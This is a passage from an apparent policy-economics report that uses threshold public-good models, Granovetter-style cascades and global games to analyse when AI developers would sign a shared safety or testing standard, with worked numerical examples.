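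Even a tiny chance that a developer's cost exceeds v can stop everyone from signing if many developers have costs just below v. In the original example, requiring unanimity works every time when v is 1. If v is 0.99 instead, each developer has a 1% chance of a cost above v. If developers expect every rival with a cost below 0.99 to sign, the chance that all four rivals sign is 96%, so signing is worthwhile only at costs below 0.95. But once rivals use that cutoff, the best response is to sign only below 0.81, then below 0.43, then below 0.03, until nobody signs. The 10% chance of a refuser did less damage at v = 2 because every other developer's cost was well below what signing was worth to it.

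### Asking more of each member

A stricter standard costs more to join. In the model, multiplying every developer's cost by some number has the same effect on who joins as dividing v, the value of success, by that number, so the first table also shows the effect of a stricter standard. If v is 10 and a stricter draft makes every cost five times higher, developers behave as if v were 2, and if it makes every cost twenty times higher, they behave as if v were 0.5.

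The chance of success can drop suddenly as the standard gets stricter. With four signatures needed and v at 2, new testing duties that raised every cost by 18% would cut the chance of success from 76% to about 51%. If they raised every cost by 20%, costs would range up to 1.2, which is the earlier case in which nobody signs. So a drafter who adds requirements one at a time, and loses only a little support after each, may have no warning that the next one will lose everybody.

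How much stricter a standard can become depends on how many members the regime needs. Starting again from v = 2, costs could rise by 78% before the best equilibrium collapsed if three developers had to sign, and almost eightfold if only two did. If all had to sign, costs could double, because every developer is pivotal if it expects the rest to sign. But as costs approached that limit, the tipping point would rise towards 1, so each developer would have to be almost certain that the others would sign.

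Stricter rules should also make a working standard more valuable. If a redraft doubles every cost but raises that value, v, from 2 to 3, its effect depends on how many members are needed. With two, the standard works 74% of the time instead of 81%, but each developer's average net gain rises from 1.5 to 2.0 because the standard does more good when it works. With four, nobody signs the redraft, and the gain falls from about 1.2 to zero. A stricter text can therefore be an improvement for a small group even if it would be useless as a standard for most of an industry.

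The economist Scott Barrett reached a related conclusion about environmental treaties in the 1990s. He argued that because no authority can force states to join or stay, a treaty can keep many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation, and a treaty that demands and achieves a lot will attract few.

This can happen even when no costs are hidden. Suppose ten identical states can each cut pollution at a cost of 1, and each cut is worth 0.3 to every state, including the one that makes it. No state would cut alone. Treaty members decide together and cut only if the benefit to each member covers its cost, which requires at least four members. With exactly four, each gains 0.2, and all four stay because the other three would stop cutting if one left. A fifth state would gain 1.2 by staying out but only 0.5 by joining. The treaty therefore has four members, although each of the ten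 states would gain 2 if they all cut.

If each cut were worth 0.6 to every state, two members would be enough to make cutting worthwhile, and the treaty would stop at two. If each cut were worth only 0.11, all ten states would have to join, and they would, for a gain of 0.1 each. As cuts become more valuable, a smaller group would keep cutting without any particular state, so a state can leave with less risk that the others will stop.

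The advice to require more members has a weakness. Dziuda and colleagues treat the requirement as a fact about the project, like the number of people needed to lift a piano. But a drafter who writes "all five or nothing" into a standard that would work with four is making a threat. If the fifth company refuses, the other four would each still gain more from the standard than it costs them, so they have good reason to relaunch it without the fifth. The fifth company can predict this and may refuse for that reason. Minimum-membership clauses in treaties are meant to make the threat believable. Without such a clause or a similar commitment, the effective requirement is the size of the smallest group that would choose to continue.

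### More candidates

A standard's scope determines how many candidates it has. Lowering a compute threshold, for example, brings in smaller developers, and a treaty can be open to ten governments or to a hundred. The effect of adding candidates depends on whether the number of members required stays the same and on how much the candidates' costs differ.

When costs are equal and known, adding candidates lowers both the chance of success and each candidate's average gain. Nöldeke and Peña proved this for the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, provided the number of members needed stays fixed at two or more. In the earlier example with known costs, the chance of success falls from 95% with five candidates to 85% with six and 62% with ten, and with seventeen or more nobody signs. Each newcomer could supply a missing signature, but everyone else relies on that possibility and becomes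 less likely to sign, and this second effect is always larger.

Experiments only partly support this. The simplest case is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough. The theory predicts that in a larger group each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments find evidence for the first prediction but typically not for the second.

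Nöldeke and Peña see "little hope" of extending their proof to private costs, and the running example shows why. At v = 2 with four signatures needed, the best chance of success falls from 76% with five candidates to 67% with six or seven, then rises to 71% with ten and 81% with twenty. A bigger group still encourages free riding, but it is also more likely to include four developers whose costs are close to zero.

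The recovery disappears if the requirement grows in proportion to the group. At v = 2, nobody signs when eight of ten are needed, even though that is the same proportion as four of five. Battaglini and Palfrey worked out how fast the requirement can grow before this happens, assuming private costs that range from zero to somewhere above v. If it grows more slowly than the two-thirds power of the number of candidates, the chance of success in the best equilibrium approaches 100% as the group gets larger. If it grows faster, nobody joins once the group passes a certain size. Roughly, when the number of candidates goes up eightfold, the requirement has to go up less than fourfold.

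The exponent of two-thirds comes from comparing the share of actors that join with the share that must join. In a large group, only actors with costs near zero join, and their share is roughly proportional to the chance of being pivotal. If m members are needed out of n, that chance is at best proportional to 1/√m, while the share that must join is m/n. The share that joins can keep up with the share required only if m√m grows no faster than n, which means m grows no faster than n^(2/3).

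If a fixed percentage of candidates must join, the number of members required grows faster than that. A regime that needs 80% of developers should therefore limit who counts as a candidate, while one that needs any four capable laboratories may gain from inviting more. Both conclusions assume that candidates are interchangeable, but small developers that do little frontier work may add signatures without adding much coverage.

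### When nobody knows how many are needed

We have assumed so far that everyone knows how many members the regime needs. That is optimistic for AI, because nobody can say with confidence whether a testing standard would still hold with one or two major developers outside it.

McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, found that more doubt about the requirement raises contributions when the value of success, v, is high compared with the cost, and lowers them when v is low. He assumed equal, known costs and compared a narrow range of possible requirements with a wider one. By contrast, Mengesha's warning that cooperation collapses when the disaster point is uncertain suggests that this doubt can only hurt.

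The reason is easy to see in his experiment. Five players each have one token, and the number of contributors needed is equally likely to be anything from one to five. However many others contribute, one more token has a one in five chance of making the difference, so everyone should contribute if success is worth more than five tokens and nobody should if it is worth less. If the players instead know that three contributors are needed, then in the best equilibrium in which they all behave alike, each contributes 62% of the time when success is worth three tokens and 79% of the time when it is worth six. Uncertainty should therefore reduce contributions to zero in the first case and raise them to 100% in the second.

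Private costs complicate the pattern. In the five-developer example, if the requirement is equally likely to be anything from one to five, each developer signs when its cost is below v/5. At v = 2, the standard then works 40% of the time, compared with 75% if everyone knows that three are needed. But uncertainty raises the chance of success from 97.8% to 100% at v = 10, where every developer signs, and from zero to 10% at v = 0.5. It also removes the equilibrium in which nobody joins, because a developer with a low cost can reasonably sign alone in case one signature is enough, but would never do so if it knew that three were needed.

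McBride tested his predictions on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played in groups of five that changed every round. The results supported the predictions only weakly. When success was worth three tokens, contributions in later rounds were more than 7% higher if players knew the requirement, a much smaller difference than he had predicted. When success was worth six, contributions were slightly higher under the widest uncertainty. In seven sessions McBride changed the amount of uncertainty halfway through, and contributions moved as predicted in four and the opposite way in three.

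Before each decision, McBride also asked players how likely they thought each possible number of other contributors was, and used their answers to calculate how likely each player believed his or her own token was to be decisive. Only 65% of decisions maximized the player's expected earnings given those beliefs. Players contributed more often when they thought they were more likely to be decisive, but their estimated contribution rate rose only from just under half to about three quarters, with no sharp jump at the point where contributing became the more profitable choice. If company boards respond as gradually as these students did, the sudden collapses in the tables would be more gradual in practice, and so would the gains from requiring one more member.

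## When each new member makes joining easier

In the cases covered so far, a developer that expected many others to sign had less reason to sign itself. But joining can also become more attractive as more developers join, which economists call *complementarity*. A company that tests for a month before release loses fewer customers if its rivals also wait a month, and a safety certificate is worth more once buyers have learned to look for it.

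Complementarity makes it hard to go first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code under which laboratories would release their code and data, record what they are unsure of and let outsiders try to refute their safety claims. A laboratory that adopted it alone would take on the extra work while competitors that ignored it gained an advantage in funding, hiring and market position. Navaie argues this from the economics of the industry and doesn't measure the cost. The first company to sign a testing standard plausibly faces the same problem. Unlike a free rider, which hopes that others will sign, this company hesitates because it fears being the only one to do so.

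### Joining points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such situations in the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists some of his applications, including attendance at faculty seminars, volleyball games, applause and bank runs. Suppose each professor will go to a seminar only if enough colleagues do. If they all expect a full room, enough may come to fill it, but if they expect few people, those who want a crowd stay away, and soon the others do too. Schelling's main finding was that one group with fixed preferences may have several equilibria.

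He also applied the idea to housing in a 1971 model, which *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) summarises. In the model, people who would each tolerate another ethnic group up to some proportion can still end up in neighbourhoods with little or no mixing. Each family that leaves changes the proportion for those who remain, which may push another family past its limit.

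In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter adapted Schelling's idea to any choice between two actions. He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. This report uses the term *joining point* instead, to avoid confusion with the number of members a regime needs.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. The first will riot even if nobody else does, the second needs to see one rioter first, the third needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person is replaced by somebody who needs to see two rioters, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will follow a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the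 first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The same reasoning applies to costs. Suppose membership is worth b times the share of actors that have joined, A. Every actor with a cost below bA then wants to be a member, so in equilibrium

A = F(bA).

The share that joins must equal the share whose costs are no higher than the benefit at that level of membership. A higher A never makes anyone less willing to join, unlike in the earlier cutoff equation.

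Granovetter also tried a crowd whose joining points follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread widens, at most about six people end up rioting until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. The average joining point stays the same, but a wider spread means more people are willing to join early, and eventually there are enough of them to bring in those near the average.

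### A cascade among five developers

Suppose five developers each hold a fifth of AI development capacity. Membership is worth 0.8 times coverage to each member, including the member's own share, and non-members get nothing. The developers' costs are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, again in units of $100 million. Each developer can see who has signed, and signs as soon as membership would be worth its cost.

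| Members, including the newcomer | Coverage | Value of membership | Newcomer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

All five join in turn, although four of them would have lost money by being the only member. Their combined gain is 2.05.

If the lowest cost rises from 0.15 to 0.17, or by $2 million, no company signs first, because a single member gets only 0.16, and the standard never starts. All five signing is still an equilibrium, since each would get 0.80 and no cost is above 0.70. The five companies miss a combined gain of $203 million because one company's cost is $2 million higher. Adding the same $2 million to any other company's cost would have changed nothing.

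A group's average willingness is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. If all five developers had a cost of 0.20, about half the average in the table, none would sign first. Macy and Evtushenko describe an extreme case, a crowd in which everyone would riot as soon as one other person did. Nobody in that crowd riots, but everyone in Granovetter's much less eager crowd does.

The low-cost end of the distribution is more informative because someone must be willing to start alone, and each group of members must then be large enough to attract the next member. If the second-lowest cost were 0.33, the standard would have only one member. Raising the highest cost to 0.90 would make the standard lose only that developer, and the other four would still join and stay.

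Knowing that one developer will refuse could help when everyone shared the benefit, but here it does harm. If the developer with a cost of 0.35 announced that it would never sign, the first two would still join. A third membership would be worth 0.48, which is too little for the developer with a cost of 0.50, so coverage would stop at 40%.

### When developers look ahead

The developers in the table look only at current membership. One with a cost of 0.17 might think further ahead. If it signs and nobody follows, it loses 0.01, but if just one other developer follows, it gains 0.15. Signing is therefore worthwhile if it thinks the chance that somebody will follow is greater than one in sixteen. If it knew the others' costs, it could be certain that somebody would follow, because the next developer needs a benefit of 0.25 to join and would get 0.32. With hidden costs it has to guess, and a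 developer with a higher cost needs a better chance. If its cost were 0.20, the chance would have to be greater than one in four.

The low end of the cost range matters just as much when all five developers decide at once and know only the distribution of one another's costs. Suppose every cost between 0.2 and 0.6 is equally likely. A developer that expects no one else to sign values membership at 0.16, which is less than the lowest possible cost, so it stays out. Nobody joining is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everybody joining. The tipping point between the two is where developers expect each rival to sign with probability one in six.

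If costs instead range from 0.1 to 0.7, their average is still 0.4, but a tenth of possible costs are below 0.16. A developer with a cost that low signs no matter what it expects the others to do, and that possibility removes the "nobody joins" equilibrium, as negative costs did earlier. The only equilibrium left is for all five to sign. They sign even if none of them has a cost below 0.16, because each knows only its own cost and decides based on what the others might do.

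With the same costs, the result is much worse if developers wait to see who signs. If each developer signed only once current membership covered its cost, the standard would not start when all five had costs of at least 0.16. The chance of that is 0.9^5, or 59%.

### Luck and small groups

A group drawn from a population may have too few willing people even when the population has enough. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where people's joining points for a riot are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody willing to start, and just over half end with at most one rioter. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

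Chance can also help. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted before reaching their joining point, failed to act after reaching it, or dropped out again. These errors happened about 3% of the time on average. With Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread, only a quarter of crowds of 100 rioted when everyone followed their joining points exactly. With errors, every crowd eventually rioted, because people who acted early bridged the gaps between joining points. Across all the distributions they tried, errors started some cascades that would otherwise have failed but never stopped one that would have succeeded.

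In groups of ten, however, errors made the results only slightly more predictable. The number of frontier AI developers is closer to ten than to 100, so a drafter shouldn't count on an accidental signature to get a standard started. It would be safer to find out which companies already come close to meeting it and make sure they are among the candidates.

A chain can also break because people are influenced more by some people than by others. When Granovetter's simulations gave friends more influence than strangers, the evenly spread crowd of 100 usually ended up with only one rioter. An AI company that pays attention mainly to its closest competitor could break a chain of signatures in the same way.

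### How good a shared benchmark must be

*Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (Dong and Wu, 2026) works out this kind of adoption in detail for government debt. It studies when banks and other institutions will adopt one government security as a common reference, for example as collateral for short-term loans. The security is more useful when more counterparties accept it, but each institution has to maintain the staff and systems to use it, and some can do that more cheaply than others.

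An institution with cost c gains bA − c by adopting, where A is the share of institutions using the security and b measures its quality as a reference. In equilibrium, A = F(bA), as before. A lone adopter gets no benefit, so zero adoption is always an equilibrium.

If an institution with cost c only just breaks even by joining, those with lower costs join too. Their share of all institutions is F(c), so quality must equal c/F(c). The lowest possible value of this ratio is the minimum quality, which Dong and Wu write as b_f. Below it, no network can sustain itself, because small networks provide too little benefit and large ones need members whose costs are too high. Dong and Wu assume that the cost distribution has a single peak and that costs near zero are rare. Under these assumptions, any quality above b_f gives exactly two equilibria with some adoption, and the smaller one is a tipping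 point.

For example, suppose the share of institutions with costs below c is c²/(1 + c²), which makes the median cost 1. The minimum quality is then 2, so universal adoption must be worth at least twice the median cost. At a quality of 2.5, the two equilibria are 20% and 80% adoption. A network that starts below 20% shrinks to nothing, while one that starts above 20% moves towards 80%.

A gradual decline in quality can end in a sudden collapse in adoption. If quality fell slowly from 2.5 to 2, adoption would fall from 80% to 50%. Just below 2, it would drop to zero. Dong and Wu show how a government could cause such a collapse by borrowing too much. At first, more debt makes the security easier to trade, but eventually it spreads the same backing over too many claims. The security then suddenly loses the part of its price that comes from common use, even though its expected repayment has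 barely changed. An AI testing standard that became slightly less relevant with each new generation of models could lose its members in the same way.

Dong and Wu also ask which equilibrium would prevail in the long run. In this part of the model, institutions reconsider one at a time and at random moments. They usually pick the more profitable option but sometimes pick the other. To find the winner, imagine adding institutions in order of cost and summing each one's private gain or loss at the moment it joins. The total is

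bA²/2 − C(A),

where C(A) is the combined cost of all adopters up to share A. If the total is positive at the high equilibrium, a large population with very few errors spends nearly all its time there. If it is negative, the population spends nearly all its time at zero.

High adoption is the long-run outcome only when quality exceeds a second value, b_p, which is always between b_f and twice b_f. At b_f, the last adopter breaks even, but everyone who joined earlier did so at a loss, so the total is negative. In the example, b_p is about 2.18, so at a quality of 2.1 an established network could last a long time but would not be the long-run outcome.

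This second result is less useful for AI standards than the tipping point. It describes large populations over unlimited time, and the wait for a switch between equilibria can grow exponentially with population size. It also depends on the kind of errors institutions make. In other theories, the equilibrium is determined by giving each player a slightly different private signal. For a few developers over a few years, the number that have already joined is likely to matter more.

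A temporary subsidy can carry a network past its tipping point. With a quality of 2.5 and 10% adoption, the network in the example would shrink. If the government paid each adopter 40% of the benefit that adopter got from the network, adoption would grow instead. The government could stop paying once adoption passed 20%, and adoption would still grow towards 80%.

Complementarity leaves one cause of free riding in place, because each adopter makes the security more useful to the others but ignores that benefit when deciding whether to adopt. Some worthwhile networks would therefore need permanent support. In the example, a network can be worth more than it costs at any quality above about 1.09, but no network can sustain itself at a quality below 2.

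In an appendix, Dong and Wu drop the assumption that costs near zero are rare. If enough institutions have very low costs and quality is high enough, zero adoption is still an equilibrium, but any network grows, however small it is at the start.

The five-developer cascade could start with no members because each developer's own share counted towards coverage. Suppose instead that a member benefits only from the other members, at 0.16 for each. Even if all five had signed, the developer with a cost of 0.70 would get only 0.64 and leave. The next developer, with a cost of 0.50, would then get only 0.48 and leave too, and the rest would follow. A drafter therefore needs to know whether a certificate has any value to a company when no other company holds one.

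### Which parts of an AI standard attract others

Shared tests are probably the clearest case in which each new member lowers the cost of joining for others. Once several developers use the same test suite and reporting forms, the next one can copy them cheaply. The effect on audit costs is less clear. In the long run, more members would support a larger auditing profession, but in the first year they would compete for the same few firms and drive up each other's fees. A developer's cost of delay should fall as its rivals join, by an amount that depends on how closely they compete.

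Recognition by customers and governments grows with membership, and companies outside the standard don't get it, so it encourages joining. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, which invites free riding. Incident reports can encourage joining or free riding, depending on who may read them. If only members can, each new member makes the collection more valuable and gives outsiders a reason to join. Making the reports public removes that reason, because outsiders learn just as much without contributing, but it may still be right because a warning that reaches every developer prevents more accidents.

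A shared danger can also produce complementarity. Suppose a thief wants the weights of any one advanced model and will steal from whichever of five companies is easiest to rob. Better security at one company does little good while the other four are careless, because the thief goes elsewhere. If the other four are already secure, the fifth company's improvement protects all five, so the last company to improve has the strongest incentive to do so.

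Navaie suggests three ways to overcome the disadvantage of going first. Conferences and journals could require the proposed practices as a condition of publication. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that laboratories wouldn't have to pay for the checking. Regulators could write the practices into codes and government purchasing rules. Each would help a laboratory that adopts the code before its competitors do. In the stalled cascade, an advantage worth just over $1 million to the first developer would bring in all five. Navaie concedes that none of these measures would remove the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability.

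A single regime can begin with complementarity and end with free riding. Suppose five developers can join a standard, at costs of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.60. Each member gains 0.10 for every developer that has joined, including itself. Once four have joined, the standard also reduces a shared danger, which is worth 0.40 to each of the five, whether or not they joined.

The first three developers join in turn, as membership becomes worth 0.10, then 0.20, then 0.30. A fourth would gain 0.80 by signing, half from membership and half from the reduced danger, so either of the remaining two would sign if it were sure the other wouldn't. But after its cost of 0.60, the signer would net 0.20, while the one that stayed out would get 0.40. Each would rather wait for the other, and since neither knows the other's cost, both may wait too long, even if the first three joined in quick succession.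 Raising the members-only benefit from 0.10 to 0.13 per member would bring in both, because even a fifth membership would then be worth 0.65, more than the cost of joining.

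## How doubt about others decides which outcome occurs

When joining is worthwhile only if enough others join, a group of developers can all sign or all stay out, depending on what they expect each other to do. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) offers a theory of which expectations will prevail. It studies *global games*, in which all players face the same conditions but each sees them with a small error of its own, and shows that even a tiny error can leave only one equilibrium.

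For a safety standard, the common condition could be the general cost of compliance, which depends on auditors' fees, the price of computing time and how long the tests take. Each company estimates that cost slightly differently.

### Two companies and one uncertain cost

*Global Games*, a survey of the theory by Morris and Shin (2000), opens with van Damme and Carlsson's example of two investors, which applies equally well to a safety standard. Suppose a standard works only if two companies both sign, in which case it is worth $100 million to each. A company that stays out gets nothing, and compliance costs both companies the same amount.

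If the cost of signing is below zero, because customers pay extra for certified models, each company signs regardless of what the other does. If the cost is above $100 million, each stays out regardless. If the cost is in between and both companies know it exactly, both signing and neither signing are equilibria.

Now suppose that each company's only information about the cost is its own estimate, which has a standard error of $10 million. A company whose estimate is above $100 million stays out. If a company's estimate is $90 million, the chance that its rival signs is at most 76%, because that is the chance that the rival's estimate is below $100 million. Signing therefore brings in at most $76 million on average, at an expected cost of $90 million, so this company stays out too. The same calculation rules out signing at any estimate above about $85 million.

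Both companies can work this out, so each knows that the other won't sign if its estimate is above $85 million. Repeating the calculation with that figure lowers the limit to $75 million, then $69 million, then $64 million. The reasoning also works upwards from zero. A company with an estimate of $10 million knows there is at least a 24% chance that its rival's estimate is negative and that the rival will sign regardless, so it signs too. Repeating this step raises the lower limit to $15 million, $25 million, $31 million and $36 million. The two limits meet at $50 million. A company with exactly that estimate thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower one, so signing brings in $50 million on average, which equals the estimated cost.

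More accurate estimates don't move this cutoff. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than $1 million, and a company's own estimate is $60 million. It knows that the cost is far below $100 million and that its rival knows this too. But the rival's estimate could be $62 million, and a rival with that estimate would have to consider that the first company's might be $64 million. After about twenty such steps, the chain reaches $100 million, where nobody signs. The possibility of an extreme cost therefore affects the decision however small the errors are.

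Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors in players' information shrink toward zero, the players end up in the equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten called *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game like this one, each player then takes the action it would prefer if the other were equally likely to take either. This equilibrium need not be the best one for the group. Both companies would gain from the standard at any cost below $100 million, but they sign only if the cost is below $50 million.

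### A rule of thumb for larger groups

*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (Morris and Shin, 2002) applies the same approach to a large group. In its contribution game, each player knows its own cost, which combines a part common to all players with a small private part. Members gain v if at least a share k of the group joins, and non-members gain nothing.

Suppose the private part of each company's cost is equally likely to be anything from −$2 million to +$2 million, and companies sign if their total cost is below $20 million. A company with a cost of exactly $20 million knows only that the general cost is between $18 million and $22 million, with every value equally likely. If the general cost is $18 million, all the others have costs below $20 million and sign. At $20 million half of them sign, at $21 million a quarter, and at $22 million none. The company therefore considers every share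 of signatures, from none to all, equally likely.

This remains true if the private differences shrink from $2 million to $2,000, because the range of possible general costs shrinks with them. However small the differences are, a company at the cutoff doesn't know whether its cost is high or low compared with the others. Morris and Shin borrow the phrase "reverberant doubt" from the writer Douglas Hofstadter for this uncertainty, which persists even when nobody has any real doubt about costs.

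If every share is equally likely, the chance that at least a share k joins is 1 − k. Joining therefore pays when

c < v(1 − k).

If v is 1, a company will bear a cost of up to 0.4 when the standard needs 60% of the group, but only up to 0.2 when it needs 80%.

A company can use this rule without going through the rounds of elimination. As Morris and Shin point out in their survey, it can estimate the cost, assume that every level of participation is equally likely, and do whatever is best on that assumption. The assumption is accurate only for a company at the cutoff. A company with a much lower cost should expect nearly everyone to join, but the rule still gives it the right decision.

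The formula treats each company as too small to affect the total. In a group of five, a company at the cutoff thinks any number of other signatures from zero to four is equally likely. If four must sign, the company needs at least three others to sign, which has a two in five chance, so the cutoff is 0.4v. The cutoff would be 0.6v if three had to sign and 0.2v if all five did.

When the benefit of joining grows with membership, the cutoff is the average benefit over all levels of participation. In the earlier cascade, membership was worth 0.16 to a lone member and 0.80 when all five had joined, and the average is 0.48. Five developers with nearly equal costs of around 0.20 would each refuse to go first in that cascade, but all five would sign if they decided simultaneously, because their costs are below the cutoff.

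Intuition can be a poor guide to these cutoffs. Morris and Shin discuss a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers, in which each lender to a country risks $10 to earn $1, and the country can repay everyone as long as no more than a third of them withdraw. In the global game, it is not an equilibrium for the lenders to stay, although Summers thought that outcome seemed fairly robust. Because two thirds of the lenders must stay, each would stay only if the possible loss were less than a third of the possible loss and gain combined, and here it is $10 out of $11.

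When companies' costs are nearly equal, almost all of them sign or almost none do. Whether the standard requires 60% or 80% of them to sign therefore rarely changes the outcome once they have decided, but the requirement has already affected what each company expected the others to do. Morris and Shin found the same for a central bank defending its currency. In the limit of very accurate information, larger reserves help only by deterring speculators, not by defeating attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

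### Why a higher requirement now hurts

Requiring more members can only make success less likely in this model, although it could make success more likely in the earlier public-good model. The results differ only because the models differ in who receives the benefit.

If everyone benefits, a lab or state gains v by signing only when exactly q − 1 others sign, whereas if only members benefit, it gains v whenever at least q − 1 others sign. Raising the requirement q always makes it less likely that at least q − 1 others sign, but it can make it more likely that exactly q − 1 do, which is why it reduced free riding in the earlier model.

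The effect can reverse even when costs are not linked. Suppose five developers have independent costs between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example, but only members receive the benefit, which is worth 0.9. In the best equilibrium, the standard works at least 99% of the time if three or fewer developers must sign, but never if four or five must.

The two cases are the same when all five must sign, because "at least four others" then means "exactly four others". The unanimity rule also shows how much the earlier results depended on developers finding the best equilibrium. With independent costs and v at 2, the standard worked 100% of the time in that equilibrium. If developers have almost identical costs, the cutoff is a fifth of v, or 0.4. Suppose the general cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, apart from a very small chance of any other value. The standard then works only about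 40% of the time, even though it would be worth at least twice its cost to every member in nearly every case.

The elimination argument can fail if fewer than all must sign and everyone benefits whether or not they sign. Morris and Shin explain that the argument relies on joining becoming more attractive as others join. If this doesn't hold near the cutoff, some patterns of error leave no equilibrium with a single cutoff. Cashman (2026) gives the same warning in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, which applies a global game to people deciding whether to put their names to a controversial statement. He cites evidence from Hong Kong that people can treat others' turnout as a substitute for their own. The rule of thumb therefore suits benefits that only members get, such as certificates and market access, but is much less reliable for the shared reduction in danger.

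### When a low cost is news about others

In a global game, unlike the case with independent costs, a company can infer something about its rivals' costs from its own, as in the earlier example with plentiful or scarce auditors. A company with a low cost therefore has two reasons to sign: signing costs it little, and others are more likely to join.

If a company's cost of joining is low because auditors have become cheaper, it can infer that its rivals' costs have fallen too. But if its cost is low because it already employs a large security team, its rivals' costs may be no lower than before.

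Extreme costs also have more influence on the outcome when developers' costs are linked. Suppose v is 1, only members benefit, and four of five developers must sign. If costs are independent and equally likely to be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, a fifth of developers sign whatever the others do, because their costs are negative. There is still an equilibrium in which only 25% sign and the standard works 2% of the time. It disappears only if more than about 22% of developers have a reason of their own to sign. If costs are linked and the private differences between them are small enough, even a very small chance of a negative cost is enough to start the upward chain of reasoning.

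There must be some such chance, however, and Cashman gets it from a "vanguard" of people who will take part whatever anyone else does. In favourable conditions, the vanguard is large enough on its own to make joining worthwhile for others. For an AI standard, the companies with negative private costs described earlier could be the vanguard. If everyone knows that no such company could exist, the equilibrium in which nobody signs remains possible.

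### What public information does

A single cutoff exists because each company relies mainly on its own estimate. A public estimate gives all the companies the same information, and if it is accurate enough, there are again several equilibria.

Morris and Shin worked out when this happens in the investment game. Let τ be the standard error of the public estimate and σ that of each private one, both as fractions of v. There is a single equilibrium, whatever figure the public estimate gives, only if

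(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

In the two-company example, where v is $100 million, a public estimate with an error of $10 million leaves one equilibrium only if the private errors are below about $3.4 million. If the public error falls to $5 million, the private errors must be below about $0.9 million. Each time the public error halves, the limit on private errors falls to about a quarter of its previous value.

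If both kinds of estimate have an error of $10 million and the published figure is $50 million, companies may sign at nearly any estimated cost below $100 million, or at hardly any above zero. The earlier examples with independent costs are an extreme case, because everyone there already knows the general conditions and only the private differences are hidden.

Public information strongly affects whether companies sign, even while the equilibrium is still unique. Suppose the public error is $10 million and the private errors are $3 million. Each company's best estimate then gives the public figure only about 8% of the weight. If the published cost is $50 million, companies sign when their best estimate is below $50 million. At a published cost of $60 million, the cutoff falls to about $18 million, and at $40 million it rises to about $82 million. A company with a low private estimate expects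 its rival's estimate to be closer to the published figure than its own. The rival expects the same in turn, and these small adjustments add up to a large shift in the cutoff.

A trade group that publishes a high cost estimate could therefore discourage companies from signing even if each of them gives it little weight. A credible low estimate from an auditor or a government would have the opposite effect, and a public statement would achieve more than a private briefing to each company. Morris and Shin cite indirect evidence from advertising. Super Bowl viewers know that many others are watching, and the economist Michael Chwe found that companies pay more per viewer to advertise during the game when they sell products that people prefer to buy if others do.

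Companies could also tell each other their estimates. Morris and Shin show that, with two investors, honest talk can produce the efficient outcome if neither gains when the other invests alone. If each gains from the other's investment whether or not it invests too, there is no equilibrium in which both tell the truth and achieve that outcome, because each wants to encourage the other even when it plans not to invest. A safety standard creates the same incentive if it also makes companies that don't join safer.

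### A few large companies

The theory can handle a small number of players, since the calculation for five similar companies is exact. Applying it to AI developers is harder because they are unequal as well as few. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to any number of players and actions. As the errors vanish, a single outcome survives, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin mention an example by Carlsson in which this happens with only three players and two actions.

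One large player can change the result considerably. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, modelled traders who profit from attacking a currency if enough of them attack. The attack succeeds if the share of trading power behind it at least equals a number measuring the economy's strength. Suppose an attack costs 40% of what success would pay. If all the traders are small and well informed, the currency falls whenever the economy's strength is below 0.6. A single trader with all the trading power doesn't need others to join, so that trader attacks at almost any strength below 1.

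A large trader generally makes small traders more willing to attack. The effect depends on how accurate the large trader's information is compared with theirs, and it can disappear. It is much larger if the small traders see the large one move first, because they can then infer what it believes about the economy. For AI standards, this adds to the earlier case for getting the largest developer to sign first, since smaller companies would learn from its public signature that a well-informed rival expects the cost to be bearable. But outsiders usually can't tell which developer has the best information, so they can't calculate a reliable cutoff for a group of one large developer and many small ones.

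### What experiments add

Harrison's *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for this way of selecting equilibria as strong. Morris and Shin cite experiments by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels in which players commonly used cutoffs even when they knew all the relevant facts. They also cite experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which groups found it harder to coordinate when success required more of them. Neither finding shows that players reason through rounds of elimination, and the rule of thumb would produce the same behaviour with much less effort.

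In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) tested whether players coordinate better when they can see that others have sought information. Students in Groningen played in pairs, with a new random partner in each of twelve rounds. Each player had 10 units and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. If the pair reached a target, both players received 15 units. Otherwise, they lost what they had contributed. The target was equally likely to be 10, which one player could meet alone, or 20, which required both to contribute everything.

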